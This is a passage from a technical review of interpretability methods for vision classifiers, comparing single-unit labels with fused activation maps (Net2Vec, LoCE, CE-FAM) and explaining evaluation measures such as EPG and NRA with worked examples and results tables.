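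In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) give the most thorough survey of labels by layer. They ran CLIP-Dissect on four vision transformers with the same architecture but different training: a supervised model, DINOv2, CLIP and MAE. The units they labeled are the 768 values that each MLP block adds to the residual channels.

In the first layers, many units share a few simple labels. "Green" labels 19 units in the first layer of the supervised model, and each of the four models has fewer than 100 distinct labels in its first layers. The number of distinct labels roughly doubles by the last layers, where each usually appears only once or twice. Colours are the largest category at first but have almost disappeared by the end. Textures and materials are common in the early and middle layers, and in MAE they account for almost half of the labelled units in the middle.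 Objects, animals and plants predominate in the later layers. The order is much the same in ResNet-50, even though attention would allow a transformer to combine information from the whole image in its first layer.

CLIP-Dissect is known to mistakenly give complicated labels to simple units in early layers, as with the zebra. This error would make early layers look more complex than they are, so it would weaken the trend rather than cause it.

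The survey doesn't show how many units are interpretable, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept the units that scored above their layer's average. That left between 309 and 331 of the 768 units on average, depending on the model. This rule keeps a similar share of units whether a layer's labels are good or bad. They chose it to make layers comparable, and acknowledge that it hides differences in how interpretable the layers are. With a fixed cut-off, DINOv2 would have had more labelled units than the other models.

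Labels also change when a model is trained further on a new task. After Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the models further on photographs of blood cells, the share of units with colour and texture labels rose, while the shares for objects, activities and living things fell. The late layers had fewer distinct labels after this training and after similar training on bird species. A researcher who fine-tunes a model therefore has to label its units again.

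### Most of a unit's effect lies outside its top images

All the methods so far describe a unit by its strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a unit's effect these descriptions leave out. They set each channel of ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss changed on each of 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They then sorted the images by the channel's activation and added up the sizes of the changes.

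| Images with the highest activation | Average share of the channel's total effect |
|---|---|
| top 15 | 0.26% |
| top 100 | 1.5% |
| top 1,000 | 10% |
| top 5,000 | 31% |
| top 25,000 | 77% |

The 100 images that CLIP-Dissect uses are about seven times as important as an average image, but together they account for only 1.5% of the effect. These figures are for a CNN and could be different for a vision transformer.

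A unit's weaker activations often come from images of something other than the concept that activates it most strongly. Channel 136 in the last block of ResNet-50 responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and at lower activations to dog-like animals. A researcher who looked only at the top images would call it a snow unit. The earlier CLIP-Dissect study found something similar for its most interpretable units. Images from the top 0.1% of activations usually matched the unit's label, but many from the top 1% and 5% were only loosely related to it. At these lower activations, colour labels fit the images better than object labels did.

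This is a serious problem for single-unit maps because people commonly scale each heat map to its own highest value. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, the "snow" unit's weak response to the dog would become the brightest part of the map.

Linear explanations describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, for example 0.8 times snow plus 0.3 times dog. This reverses fusion, which combines units to locate a concept. The method estimates the probability that each concept is present in each image, using either human labels or SigLIP, a vision-language model similar to CLIP. It then searches for up to ten concepts whose weighted sum predicts the unit's activation over its full range. It adds a concept only if doing so raises the correlation between predicted and actual activations by more than 0.02.

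Oikarinen and Weng compared descriptions by having a second SigLIP model use each one to predict the unit's activations on new images. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and real activations in ViT-B/16.

| Units | CLIP-Dissect label | Linear explanation |
|---|---|---|
| MLP hidden neurons, last layer | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Residual channels, last layer | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| MLP hidden neurons, second-last layer | 0.11 | 0.31 |
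| Residual channels, second-last layer | 0.09 | 0.26 |

Residual channels are harder to describe than hidden neurons in both layers, as expected from the argument from rotation. The gap is large in the last layer and fairly small in the one before it. A few hidden neurons reached correlations above 0.9, so some units come close to representing one concept. For most units, even the better description predicts little, since a correlation of 0.35 corresponds to about 12% of the variance and 0.15 to about 2%.

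The linear explanations of the hidden neurons in the last layer contain fewer than two concepts on average. Much of their advantage must therefore come from something other than length, probably from fitting the whole range of activations, though they also use a different list of concepts and a stronger vision-language model, SigLIP. They may also benefit from the test's use of SigLIP to make the predictions. When Oikarinen and Weng used a CLIP model for the predictions instead in their ResNet-50 experiments, the linear explanations' scores fell more than those of the other descriptions but were still higher.

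None of these scores measures location. Oikarinen and Weng recorded only the CLS token in the last layer and averaged over all tokens in the layer before it. A residual channel with a poor score could still have a clean map, although there is no particular reason to expect one.

A unit can match several concepts, and several units can match the same one. The 19 units labelled "green" all carry some information about that colour. Fong and Vedaldi counted how often the same channel in AlexNet was the best single choice for several concepts. In the first layer, around 15% of the channels were each the best choice for at least 20 concepts, while other layers had many channels that were never the best choice for any. Some sharing was inevitable, since the study had 682 concepts with masks and the first layer has only 64 channels. Other cases look more meaningful. One channel in the last convolutional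 layer responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, a sensible category that has no label in Broden.

### Net2Vec learns weights over all channels

If the best channel for "sheep" also responds to horses, adding other channels might separate the two. Net2Vec was an early systematic test of this idea, using the same Broden masks as Network Dissection. Fong and Vedaldi thresholded every channel in a layer at its top 0.5% of values and learned one weight per channel for each concept. The predicted mask at position p is

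$$M(p) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(p) > T_k]\right),$$

where the indicator is 1 if the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 otherwise, and σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Cutting M at one half is the same as asking whether the weights of the active channels add up to more than zero.

Training chooses the weights that minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{p}\Bigl[\alpha\,M(p)\,L(p) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-M(p))\,(1-L(p))\Bigr],$$

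where N is the number of training images, L(p) is 1 on the concept and 0 elsewhere, and α is one minus the average share of the image that the concept covers. If fish cover 5% of the picture on average, α is 0.95 and a fish pixel counts 19 times as much as a background pixel. Without this correction, an empty mask would be right about 95% of the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi call the objective a cross-entropy, but it lacks the usual logarithms. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that this makes the optimisation non-convex, so training may stop at a solution that is not the best one.

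Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single channel and learned the combination's weights on the same training images, then scored both on other images. This made the comparison fair in one important respect, since the combination was not guaranteed to score higher. It sometimes scored lower than the single channel.

| AlexNet convolutional layer | Concepts for which combined channels matched or beat the best single channel |
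|---|---|
| 1 | 91.6% |
| 2 | 86.8% |
| 3 | 84.0% |
| 4 | 82.3% |
| 5 | 75.7% |

For some colours, the combination scored up to four times as high as the best channel. In networks trained without labels, combining channels raised the average score five- or sixfold, compared with two- to fourfold in supervised networks. This suggests that training without labels spreads concepts across more channels. Most of the concepts for which the combination scored lower than the best channel had fewer than 100 training images, which led the weights to overfit, or covered less than 1% of the picture, which made training unstable.

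The fixed threshold probably exaggerates the gain. A single channel is active at only 0.5% of all positions, so it can rarely cover a large object, even if it represents that object well. Fong and Vedaldi found many images of dogs and trains in which the best channel never exceeded its threshold. A combination of 256 such channels has an average of 1.3 active channels at each position, so it can mark far more of the image. Some of Net2Vec's advantage may come from this greater coverage, and a single channel with a lower threshold might have done better. Fitting each channel's threshold to the training masks as well would have made the comparison fairer.

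Fong and Vedaldi also asked how many channels a concept needs. They learned weights for all channels, kept the few with the largest absolute weights, and learned new weights for those alone. In the last convolutional layer, scores for outlining materials and parts of objects were highest with 8 of the 256 channels. Scores for objects were highest with 16, and scores for colours with 128. Adding more channels made the results for materials and parts worse, which they attribute to less stable training. A concept in this CNN is therefore spread over more than one channel, but usually far from all of them. The argument from rotation suggests that concepts are spread more widely across residual channels, so these numbers are a poor guide to how many channels a vision transformer needs.

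For most concepts in the deeper layers, channels with a high individual IoU also tended to receive a large positive weight. Fong and Vedaldi set negative weights to zero before measuring this relationship, so the result does not describe channels that help through negative weights.

### One set of weights per image

Net2Vec uses one set of weights for every image of a concept. In their method, local concept embeddings (LoCE), Mikriukov and colleagues instead fit a separate set of weights to the mask in each image, applying the Net2Vec loss to raw activations. They tested LoCE on six networks, including ViT-B/16, Swin (a transformer that restricts attention to local windows) and DETR (an object detector that combines a CNN with a transformer). In the vision transformers, the units are the outputs of MLP blocks.

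On photographs from MS COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, the fitted maps for ViT-B/16 had a mean IoU of 0.69 in the fourth layer and 0.55 in the twelfth. Each map is scored on the same mask used to fit its weights, so these IoUs are much less impressive than they sound. ViT-B/16 has 196 patch tokens, and LoCE has 768 weights. If the tokens are linearly independent, some choice of weights can produce any pattern of patch scores, even one that outlines an arbitrary region. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit here, but with almost four weights per patch, this seems optimistic.

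Averaging the weights over many images gives a better test, since a pattern that fits only one image should mostly cancel out. Mikriukov and colleagues found that the average over all images of a concept performed about as well as a 16-channel version of Net2Vec and worse than full Net2Vec. They also grouped similar sets of weights and averaged within each group. These group averages matched full Net2Vec or did slightly better, but the researchers scored each image with the group average that suited it best, an advantage Net2Vec lacked because it has a single set of weights.

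In an example Mikriukov and colleagues give from EfficientNet, a CNN, Network Dissection produced the poorest masks. But they did not use Network Dissection's usual threshold. For all methods, they marked every position with a score above zero, which for a single channel means every positive activation. This probably made the single-channel masks worse, whereas in Net2Vec's own comparison the threshold was too strict. The results of both studies favour combinations, but neither study used the best threshold for single channels.

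The differences between images are more informative than the scores. Mikriukov and colleagues clustered the weights from many concepts together and measured each cluster's purity, the share of it that belongs to its most common concept.

| ViT-B/16 layer | Mean IoU on the image used for fitting | Cluster purity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

The two measures move in opposite directions across the layers. In the fourth layer, weights that separate an object from the rest of its image are easy to find, but they have little in common with the weights for the same kind of object in other images. For example, they may pick out the colour of one bus. By the last layer, the weights fit each image less well but are more closely tied to the concept. A good fit on one image is therefore weak evidence that a layer represents the concept in general.

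Even in the last layer, the weights for one concept often form several clusters. In the detectors, the weights for "car" formed separate clusters for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars, while in the classifiers, including ViT-B/16, only the first two appeared. The weights for cars, trucks and buses overlapped, partly because MS COCO annotators had given the same vehicle two different labels, and partly because "truck" includes both vans and articulated lorries.

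Random variation in the fitting is unlikely to explain all of this. When Mikriukov and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 10% of the maximum pixel value to an image, the new weights for the last layer of ViT-B/16 still correlated with the old ones at 0.84.

The background may explain much of this clustering, however. LoCE weights separate an object from the rest of its image, so the best weights depend on the background as well as the object. A cat on a sofa needs different weights from a cat next to a dog, even if the network represents both cats identically. When Mikriukov and colleagues searched for images whose weights were similar to those for a cat beside a monitor, they found other cats beside monitors. The clusters therefore don't establish that a concept occupies several separate regions of activation space, or that it lies on a curved surface. To test whether the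 background is responsible, Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting the same object onto many different backgrounds and fitting one set of weights to all of them. If the clusters remained, the background could not be the cause.

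## How CE-FAM fuses activation maps

Unlike Net2Vec and LoCE, CE-FAM (Concept-based Explanation via Fusion of Activation Maps) can compute weights for a concept without masks of it. Kuroki and Yamasaki use CLIP as the source of knowledge about concepts and compute the weights in the same way as Grad-CAM.

### Grad-CAM's weights

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, wanted to show which parts of an image lead a CNN to a given class. Let y be the network's score for "tench" before the softmax. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of y with respect to the value of channel k at each position p and averages it over all P positions. The averages are the weights of the fused map:

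$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad M(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A_k(p)\Bigr).$$

The ReLU sets negative sums to zero, removing positions that probably belong to other classes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps made without the ReLU located objects less well.

In some CNNs these weights have an exact meaning. ResNet50 averages each channel of its last layer over all positions and then applies one linear layer with weights w_k and a constant b, so

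$$y = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{1}{P}\sum_p A_k(p) + b = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p\Bigl(\sum_k w_k A_k(p)\Bigr) + b.$$

Grad-CAM's α_k is proportional to w_k here, so the map's value at each position before the ReLU is proportional to what that position adds to the score.

Other architectures don't guarantee this. If raising a channel's value increases the "tench" score on the left of the image and lowers it equally on the right, the average gradient is zero and the channel drops out of the map. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, avoid the averaging by multiplying each value by its own gradient. They prove that this recovers each position's contribution exactly in CNNs that end in a single fully connected layer. Yet in a ResNet-34 variant of this type, HiResCAM's maps had a mean IoU of 29.1% with the objects' masks,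 compared with 31.8% for Grad-CAM. Draelos and Carin conclude that IoU should never be used to judge whether a saliency map is correct, because a model may rely on something outside the object, but this objection doesn't apply to concept maps.

### A score for a concept

Selvaraju and colleagues noted that y can be any differentiable output, not just a class score. CE-FAM differentiates the score of a concept. An ImageNet classifier has no output for concepts such as "fish" or "wood", so Kuroki and Yamasaki attach a second network that computes concept scores and leave the classifier unchanged.

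CE-FAM first averages each channel over all positions, which gives one vector per layer, and then joins these vectors into one long vector z. In ResNet50, it uses four layers with 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, so z has 3,840 numbers. It includes early layers because late ones may have lost simple properties such as colour.

A small MLP, the translator h, then turns z into an imitation of CLIP's embedding of the same image. For ResNet50 it has three layers, which reduce the 3,840 numbers to 2,048, then 1,024, then 512, the length of a CLIP embedding. The activation function is tanh, which can output negative values, as CLIP's embeddings contain them. The score for concept t is the dot product with CLIP's embedding of a text such as "a photo of a fish":

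$$S^t = h(z)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(t).$$

Backpropagating this score gives one weight per channel, by the same formula as in Grad-CAM:

$$\beta^t_k = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \frac{\partial S^t}{\partial A_k(p)}, \qquad M^t(p) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \beta^t_k A_k(p)\Bigr).$$

The translator learns from ImageNet's training images, using two losses. Both are mean squared errors (MSE):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{emb}} = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(h(z),\,E_{\text{image}}(x)\bigr), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}} = \mathrm{MSE}\bigl(S^t,\;E_{\text{image}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(t)\bigr).$$

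The total loss is L_emb + 0.001 L_sim. The embedding loss, L_emb, needs only images, but the similarity loss, L_sim, also needs a list of concepts because it compares the translator's score for each concept with CLIP's.

Both losses penalise the translator's error, r = h(z) − E_image(x). The error in the score for concept t is r · E_text(t), so the similarity loss penalises r again, but only along the directions of the listed concepts. This gives errors in those directions more weight. A translator that copied CLIP perfectly would make both losses zero. Kuroki and Yamasaki can leave out the similarity loss with only a small drop in accuracy. Even with it, they can map a concept that was not on the list by embedding a new text.

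### Four patches and three channels

Suppose a photograph has four patches, which show a fish's head, its tail, the angler's hand and the sky. One channel responds to the head and the hand, another to the tail and the hand, and a third to the hand alone. The weights for "fish" are 1, 1 and −2.

| | Head | Tail | Hand | Sky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
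| A₁ + A₂ − 2A₃ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fused map covers only the fish, which no single channel does. A₃ doesn't respond to the fish, but without it the sum would be (1, 1, 2, 0), which is brightest on the hand. If the third weight were −3, the hand's sum would be −1, which the ReLU would set to zero.

The translator receives only the averages of these maps, which are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25, so it has to learn the weights by comparing whole images. Suppose a photograph of the fish without the hand has averages of 0.25, 0.25 and 0, and one of the hand without the fish has averages of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25. If CLIP's score for "fish" is 0.5 for the first photograph and 0 for the second, a linear translator can match both scores only if the first two weights add up to 2 and the third is −2. Other photographs would be needed to determine how the 2 is divided between the first two weights.

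CE-FAM then applies weights learned from averages to each patch separately. This works if a channel's value means much the same at every patch, but the training includes no check on location. As in CLIP-Dissect, a channel that responds to water can therefore be mistaken for a fish channel, and neither loss would penalise the map for highlighting the water.

### Choosing a layer

ResNet50's four layers give four maps for each concept. To choose among them, CE-FAM measures how much the concept score depends on each layer's most important channels. The importance of channel k is β_k z_k, its weight times its pooled value. CE-FAM masks the top channels, for example 20, one at a time from most to least important, leaving the earlier ones masked. Masking replaces a channel's pooled value with the mean over all channels in the layer. The layer's association score is the area under the curve of the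 resulting drops in the concept score, and CE-FAM uses the map from the layer with the highest association score.

Suppose the score for "fish" starts at 0.30. Masking three channels in the last layer, one at a time, lowers it to 0.24, 0.21 and 0.20, while doing the same in the first layer lowers it to 0.29, 0.29 and 0.28. The average fall is about 0.08 in the last layer and 0.01 in the first, so CE-FAM uses the last layer's map.

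This procedure favours layers that concentrate a concept in a few channels. If a layer spreads "fish" evenly over hundreds of channels, masking 20 of them will barely lower the score, however good the fused map is. Twenty channels also make up 8% of ResNet50's first layer but only 1% of its last. A channel whose value is close to the layer's mean hardly changes when CE-FAM masks it, even if its importance is high.

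### A concept's contribution to the prediction

CE-FAM uses the same masking to measure how much a concept contributes to the classifier's decision. It masks the channels that matter most for "fish", in the same order, but records how much the probability of "tench" falls. If the probability rises, the contribution is negative. The classifier doesn't compute the pooled values in the earlier layers, so the masking there must presumably act on the activation maps themselves, with the rest of the network run again.

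Kuroki and Yamasaki used this score to investigate why ResNet50 had labelled a photograph of an indigo bunting, a blue bird, as a goldfinch. The concept "yellow" had a large negative contribution to "indigo bunting", and when they hid the patches in the yellow region, the classifier gave the right label. This result supports the explanation, because hiding part of the input is a separate check on it. However, they tested only one photograph and report no comparison with hiding other patches of the same total area. They also acknowledge that contributions are hard to validate because they have no ground truth.

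Polysemantic channels make the score harder to interpret. If "fish" and "water" have the same top 20 channels in the same order, masking for one is identical to masking for the other, so their contributions to "tench" must be equal, even though the classifier might rely on only one of them. For the same reason, one can't add up the contributions of several concepts to get their joint effect.

### From ResNet50 to ViT-B/16

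For ViT-B/16, Kuroki and Yamasaki arrange the patch tokens from an encoder block as activation maps, citing the pytorch-grad-cam library for this step. The pooled vector is then the average of the patch tokens, with 768 numbers per block. They train the translator on only the final layer for their test on ImageNet's object classes.

In ResNet50, a channel with a negative weight can only darken the fused map, because the channel maps come after a ReLU and contain no negative values. Residual channels in the vision transformer can contain negative values, and multiplying these by a negative weight brightens the map.

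The classifier doesn't use the patch tokens from the last encoder block. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.vision_transformer*, which defines the ViT-B/16 that Kuroki and Yamasaki used, passes only the CLS token to the class head. The gradient of any class score with respect to the final patch tokens is therefore exactly zero, and the pytorch-grad-cam guide, *How does it work with Vision Transformers*, tells users to choose an earlier layer. CE-FAM avoids this problem because its translator uses the patch tokens directly and gives them non-zero weights, so it can draw a clear map of a fish from values that the classifier doesn't use.

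Such a map may still be informative about the classifier, because much of a final patch token was already in the residual stream one block earlier, where attention could pass it to the CLS token. But masking channels in the final patch tokens can't change the class score, so every concept's contribution would be zero there. Kuroki and Yamasaki show contributions only for ResNet50.

Masking individual channels also suits residual channels poorly. The association score masks 20 of the 768 coordinates, so it depends on the choice of axes. The fused map doesn't, because the translator's first layer is a full matrix and can compensate for any rotation of the stream. If concepts are spread as widely as the argument from rotation suggests, the 20 masked coordinates will usually carry only a small part of any one concept.

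A result from Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto's *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2026) fits this concern. For each prediction, they picked the six units that contributed most, generated an image that strongly activated them, and had the classifier label it. ResNet-50 gave the original label to 92% of these images, but a vision transformer did so for 11%. With six SAE features of the transformer instead of six raw units, the figure was 99%.

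### What the weights mean

For the gradient that flows through the pooled values, the weights have a simple form. Let J(z) be the matrix of derivatives of the translator's 512 outputs with respect to the pooled values. Then

$$\beta^t = \frac{1}{P}\,J(z)^{\top} E_{\text{text}}(t).$$

In the last layer, this is the whole gradient, and it is the same at every position, so averaging it over positions loses no information. In earlier layers, backpropagation also passes through the rest of the classifier, and the gradient can vary by position. The weights depend on the image through z, on the translator through J, and on CLIP through the text embedding and the translator's training.

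The weights depend on the image because the translator uses tanh, whose slope is 1 at an input of 0 but only 0.07 at an input of 2. A channel that acts through a single hidden value of the translator can have a weight in one photograph that is one-fourteenth as large as in another. This could be useful if concepts lie on curved surfaces, but CE-FAM doesn't find one fixed concept vector for "fish". The values in the map also don't add up to the concept score, as they would with a linear translator, apart from a constant.

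The main alternative is to keep the translator linear. Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, trained a translator consisting of only a matrix and a constant vector, with essentially the same embedding loss. J and the weights for a concept are then the same for every image. They chose this form because a more flexible translator might change the meaning of its input. With this translator, classifiers trained only on ImageNet could recognise new categories from text, sometimes more accurately than CLIP.

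CE-FAM's translator for ResNet50 has about 10.5 million weights, whereas a linear one for ResNet50's last layer would need about one million. The extra capacity may help the translator imitate CLIP, but it also makes it harder to tell whether the classifier itself learned the concept. If the classifier represents scales, fins and water separately and never combines them, the translator could still learn to combine them into "fish". Kuroki and Yamasaki did not compare their translator with a linear one, so it is unclear how much of the maps' quality depends on the extra capacity.

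CLIP's limits also affect the map. Kuroki and Yamasaki note that prominent features in an image tend to dominate CLIP's scores, at the expense of finer concepts. If CLIP's embedding barely encodes a fishing line, the translator may miss it even if the classifier represents it well. A blank map for "fishing line" is therefore weak evidence that the classifier lacks the concept.

Even a good map does not show that the classifier uses the concept. The translator works like a probe, a small model trained to predict a property from activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) gives an example from a vision transformer trained to count objects. In the final layers, a linear probe could predict the count from an object's patch token more than 90% of the time,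 but swapping in tokens from an image with a different count did not change the model's answer.

Yamauchi and colleagues object to translators that imitate CLIP's embedding of a whole image, because such translators describe what is visible instead of what drove the prediction. In their example, Moayeri and colleagues' method explained the label "cat" with the word "cushions". CE-FAM trains its translator towards the same kind of target, so the objection also applies to its concept scores and maps. Its contribution score partly addresses the objection, since "cushions" could have a high concept score and still contribute nothing to "cat".

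*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) relies more on the classifier's activations. Its method draws a small red circle at each position of an image and records how well CLIP matches the result to each of 25 named concepts, which gives one map per concept. It holds these maps fixed and searches for one direction per concept in the classifier's activation space, so that the maps and directions together rebuild the activations. A concept that CLIP detects but that doesn't help to rebuild the activations should get little weight. This still can't separate information the classifier uses from information it doesn't, because activations can contain what *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls "leftover" information from earlier processing. Akash and colleagues therefore also removed the top concepts and measured how far the classifier's performance fell.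 On a ResNet34, their named concepts scored 0.90 on this test, behind FACE's 0.94. FACE fits its concepts to the classifier's outputs but can't name them.

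## Fused and single-unit maps scored on the same images

Kuroki and Yamasaki scored CE-FAM's maps against segmentation masks and compared them with single-unit maps from CLIP-Dissect and WWW (Ahn, Kim and Kim, 2024). All three methods used the same CLIP model as their source of concepts and were applied to the same ImageNet-trained classifiers, ResNet50, ResNet18 and ViT-B/16. CLIP-Dissect gives every unit exactly one label, whereas WWW lets a unit have several if they score almost as well as its best one. The baseline map for "fish" is the activation map of the unit that best matches "fish", if there is one.

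The masks came from two collections, ImageNet-S and Broden. ImageNet-S adds masks to ImageNet photographs, so its concepts are object classes the classifiers learned. Broden has 63,305 images, and the test used its masks for 584 objects, 234 parts, 32 materials and 11 colours.

### Three measures

The energy-based pointing game (EPG) is the share of a map's total value that falls inside the mask:

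$$\mathrm{EPG} = \frac{\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{mask}} M(p)}{\sum_{p} M(p)}.$$

A uniform map has an EPG equal to the share of the image that the mask covers. A map with only a bright dot on the fish's eye has an EPG of 1, although it misses most of the fish. Kuroki and Yamasaki therefore treat EPG as a secondary measure and propose normalized region accuracy (NRA).

To compute NRA, one marks the top n% of the map's values, calculates the IoU with the mask, and repeats this for many values of n. The area under the resulting curve, AUC, summarises the map at all thresholds. Two reference curves put this area on a common scale. The upper curve belongs to an ideal map, which ranks every pixel of the concept above every other pixel, and the lower one to a random map. Then

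$$\mathrm{NRA} = \frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{low}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{high}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{low}}},$$

which is 1 for an ideal map, about 0 for a random one, and negative for a map that is worse than random.

Suppose a map for "fish" on the same four-patch photograph has the values 0.9 on the fish's head, 0.7 on the angler's hand, 0.4 on the fish's tail and 0.1 on the sky. Its EPG is 1.3/2.1, or 0.62. The IoUs at four thresholds are as follows, where the random map marks the same share of the fish as of everything else.

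| Share marked | Patches marked | This map | Ideal map | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | head | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | head, hand | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 75% | head, hand, tail | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| 100% | all | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Mean | | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.365 |

The NRA is (0.500 − 0.365)/(0.667 − 0.365), or 0.45. If the hand and the tail swapped values, the NRA would rise to 1, because it depends only on the order of the values, while EPG would rise only to 0.76. EPG also changes when a constant is added to the whole map, which is awkward for residual channels because their values can be negative. Kuroki and Yamasaki don't say how they treated negative values in the baselines' maps, so NRA is the safer measure for ViT-B/16.

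The reference curves matter because the size of the concept has a large effect on AUC. With many evenly spaced thresholds and a concept that covers a share f of the image, the two areas are

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{high}} = \frac{f}{2} + f\ln\frac{1}{f}, \qquad \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{low}} = r\left(1 - r\ln\frac{1}{f}\right), \quad r = \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

Without normalisation, the AUC scores would largely reflect how much of the image each concept fills. A random map of an object that fills half the image scores 0.31, which is higher than the 0.28 for an ideal map of an object that fills a tenth of it.

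The hit rate is the share of all samples whose map has an NRA above 0.5. The map in the example would narrowly miss.

### ImageNet-S

On ImageNet-S, each method used only the classifier's final layer and its best-ranked map for the image's class.

| Classifier | Measure | CLIP-Dissect | WWW | CE-FAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | EPG | 0.241 | 0.437 | 0.666 |
| ViT-B/16 | NRA | 0.171 | 0.448 | 0.671 |
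| ViT-B/16 | Hit rate | 0.045 | 0.038 | 0.783 |
| ResNet50 | EPG | 0.614 | 0.625 | 0.619 |
| ResNet50 | NRA | 0.588 | 0.595 | 0.614 |
| ResNet50 | Hit rate | 0.662 | 0.674 | 0.744 |
| ResNet18 | EPG | 0.504 | 0.503 | 0.528 |
| ResNet18 | NRA | 0.563 | 0.527 | 0.492 |
| ResNet18 | Hit rate | 0.260 | 0.138 | 0.531 |

On ViT-B/16, the fused maps hit 78% of the time and the single-unit maps about 4%. On ResNet50, all three methods score similarly, and WWW has a slightly higher EPG than CE-FAM. CE-FAM does about as well on the transformer as on ResNet50, so the results for the two classifiers differ mostly because the single-unit maps do much worse on the transformer.

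The hit rates also differ widely for ResNet18, even though it is a CNN, but its single-unit maps have a higher average NRA than its fused maps. Only ViT-B/16 combines low hit rates for single-unit maps with a clearly lower NRA, so NRA is better evidence than hit rate that transformers are a special case.

Ahn and colleagues had already applied WWW to a ViT-B/16, but only to its 1,000 output units, one for each class. With ImageNet's class names as candidate labels, WWW's labels included the exact class name for 95.5% of these units, the same share as on ResNet-50. The naming procedure therefore works on a transformer when the units have clear meanings. Kuroki and Yamasaki, however, found no consistent theme in the images that WWW picked out for individual residual channels.

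### Broden

Broden is harder, since its photographs often contain many labelled things at once and the concepts are more varied. For the best-ranked map on ViT-B/16, the scores by type of concept are:

| Type | CLIP-Dissect, NRA / hit rate | WWW, NRA / hit rate | CE-FAM, NRA / hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.134 / 0.013 | 0.233 / 0.018 | 0.401 / 0.385 |
| Parts | 0.108 / 0.005 | 0.206 / 0.004 | 0.253 / 0.169 |
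| Colours | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.170 / 0.039 | 0.183 / 0.058 |
| Materials | 0.177 / 0.033 | 0.318 / 0.005 | 0.253 / 0.161 |
| Average | 0.105 / 0.013 | 0.232 / 0.017 | 0.273 / 0.193 |

CE-FAM's average hit rate is more than ten times that of either baseline, but it still misses four times out of five. Even for objects, its hit rate is about half what it was on ImageNet-S. On ResNet50, the average hit rates are 0.149 for CE-FAM, 0.105 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.048 for WWW, so the gap is again much wider on the transformer.

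The averages give each type equal weight, so 11 colours count as much as 584 objects. This matters for CLIP-Dissect, whose colour scores on ViT-B/16 are exactly zero. Its EPG for colours is also zero, which would require every colour map to be zero everywhere inside its mask. More likely, no unit received a colour label and the zeros stand for missing data. Without those zeros, CLIP-Dissect's average NRA would be 0.140, still well below CE-FAM's.

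For the ResNets, Kuroki and Yamasaki also ran an easier test, in which they took each method's four best-ranked maps and scored the one that best matched the mask. On ResNet50, this raised CE-FAM's hit rate from 0.149 to 0.247, CLIP-Dissect's from 0.105 to 0.199 and WWW's from 0.048 to 0.114. CE-FAM's four maps come from four layers, so its increase shows that its rule for choosing a layer often misses the best one. The lower figures are more realistic because an unlabelled photograph has no mask to choose with.

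### Where fusion loses

Fusion does worse on colours in the ResNets. With the best-ranked map on ResNet50, CE-FAM's hit rate is 0.044, compared with 0.154 for CLIP-Dissect. On ResNet18, it is 0.049, compared with 0.113 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.098 for WWW. Kuroki and Yamasaki suggest that a few channels are enough to represent a colour and that a weighted sum over many channels adds noise.

This is plausible but hard to reconcile with Net2Vec, where weights fitted to masks outlined colours best when they combined half of a layer's channels. Summing many channels can evidently work for colours if the weights are good. The problem may be CE-FAM's weights, which come from CLIP's description of the whole image. Almost every photograph contains some grey, and CLIP's training does little to make it encode where the grey is.

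In the easier test on ResNet50, CE-FAM and CLIP-Dissect have almost the same average unnormalised AUC for colours, 0.100 and 0.101, but their NRAs are 0.294 and 0.393. Large regions affect the average AUC more than the average NRA. CE-FAM's lower NRA therefore probably comes mainly from small patches of colour, unless the concepts that CLIP-Dissect left out account for it.

WWW also has a higher NRA than CE-FAM for materials on ViT-B/16 (0.318 against 0.253), and both baselines have a higher NRA on ImageNet-S with ResNet18. But the baselines have much lower hit rates in these cases. The two metrics can favor different methods because they cover different samples.

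### Missing labels and bad maps

If no unit matches a concept, CLIP-Dissect and WWW have no map for it. Kuroki and Yamasaki leave such concepts out of the baselines' EPG and NRA but count them as misses in the hit rate. CE-FAM can produce a map for every concept, so nothing is left out of its averages. For a baseline,

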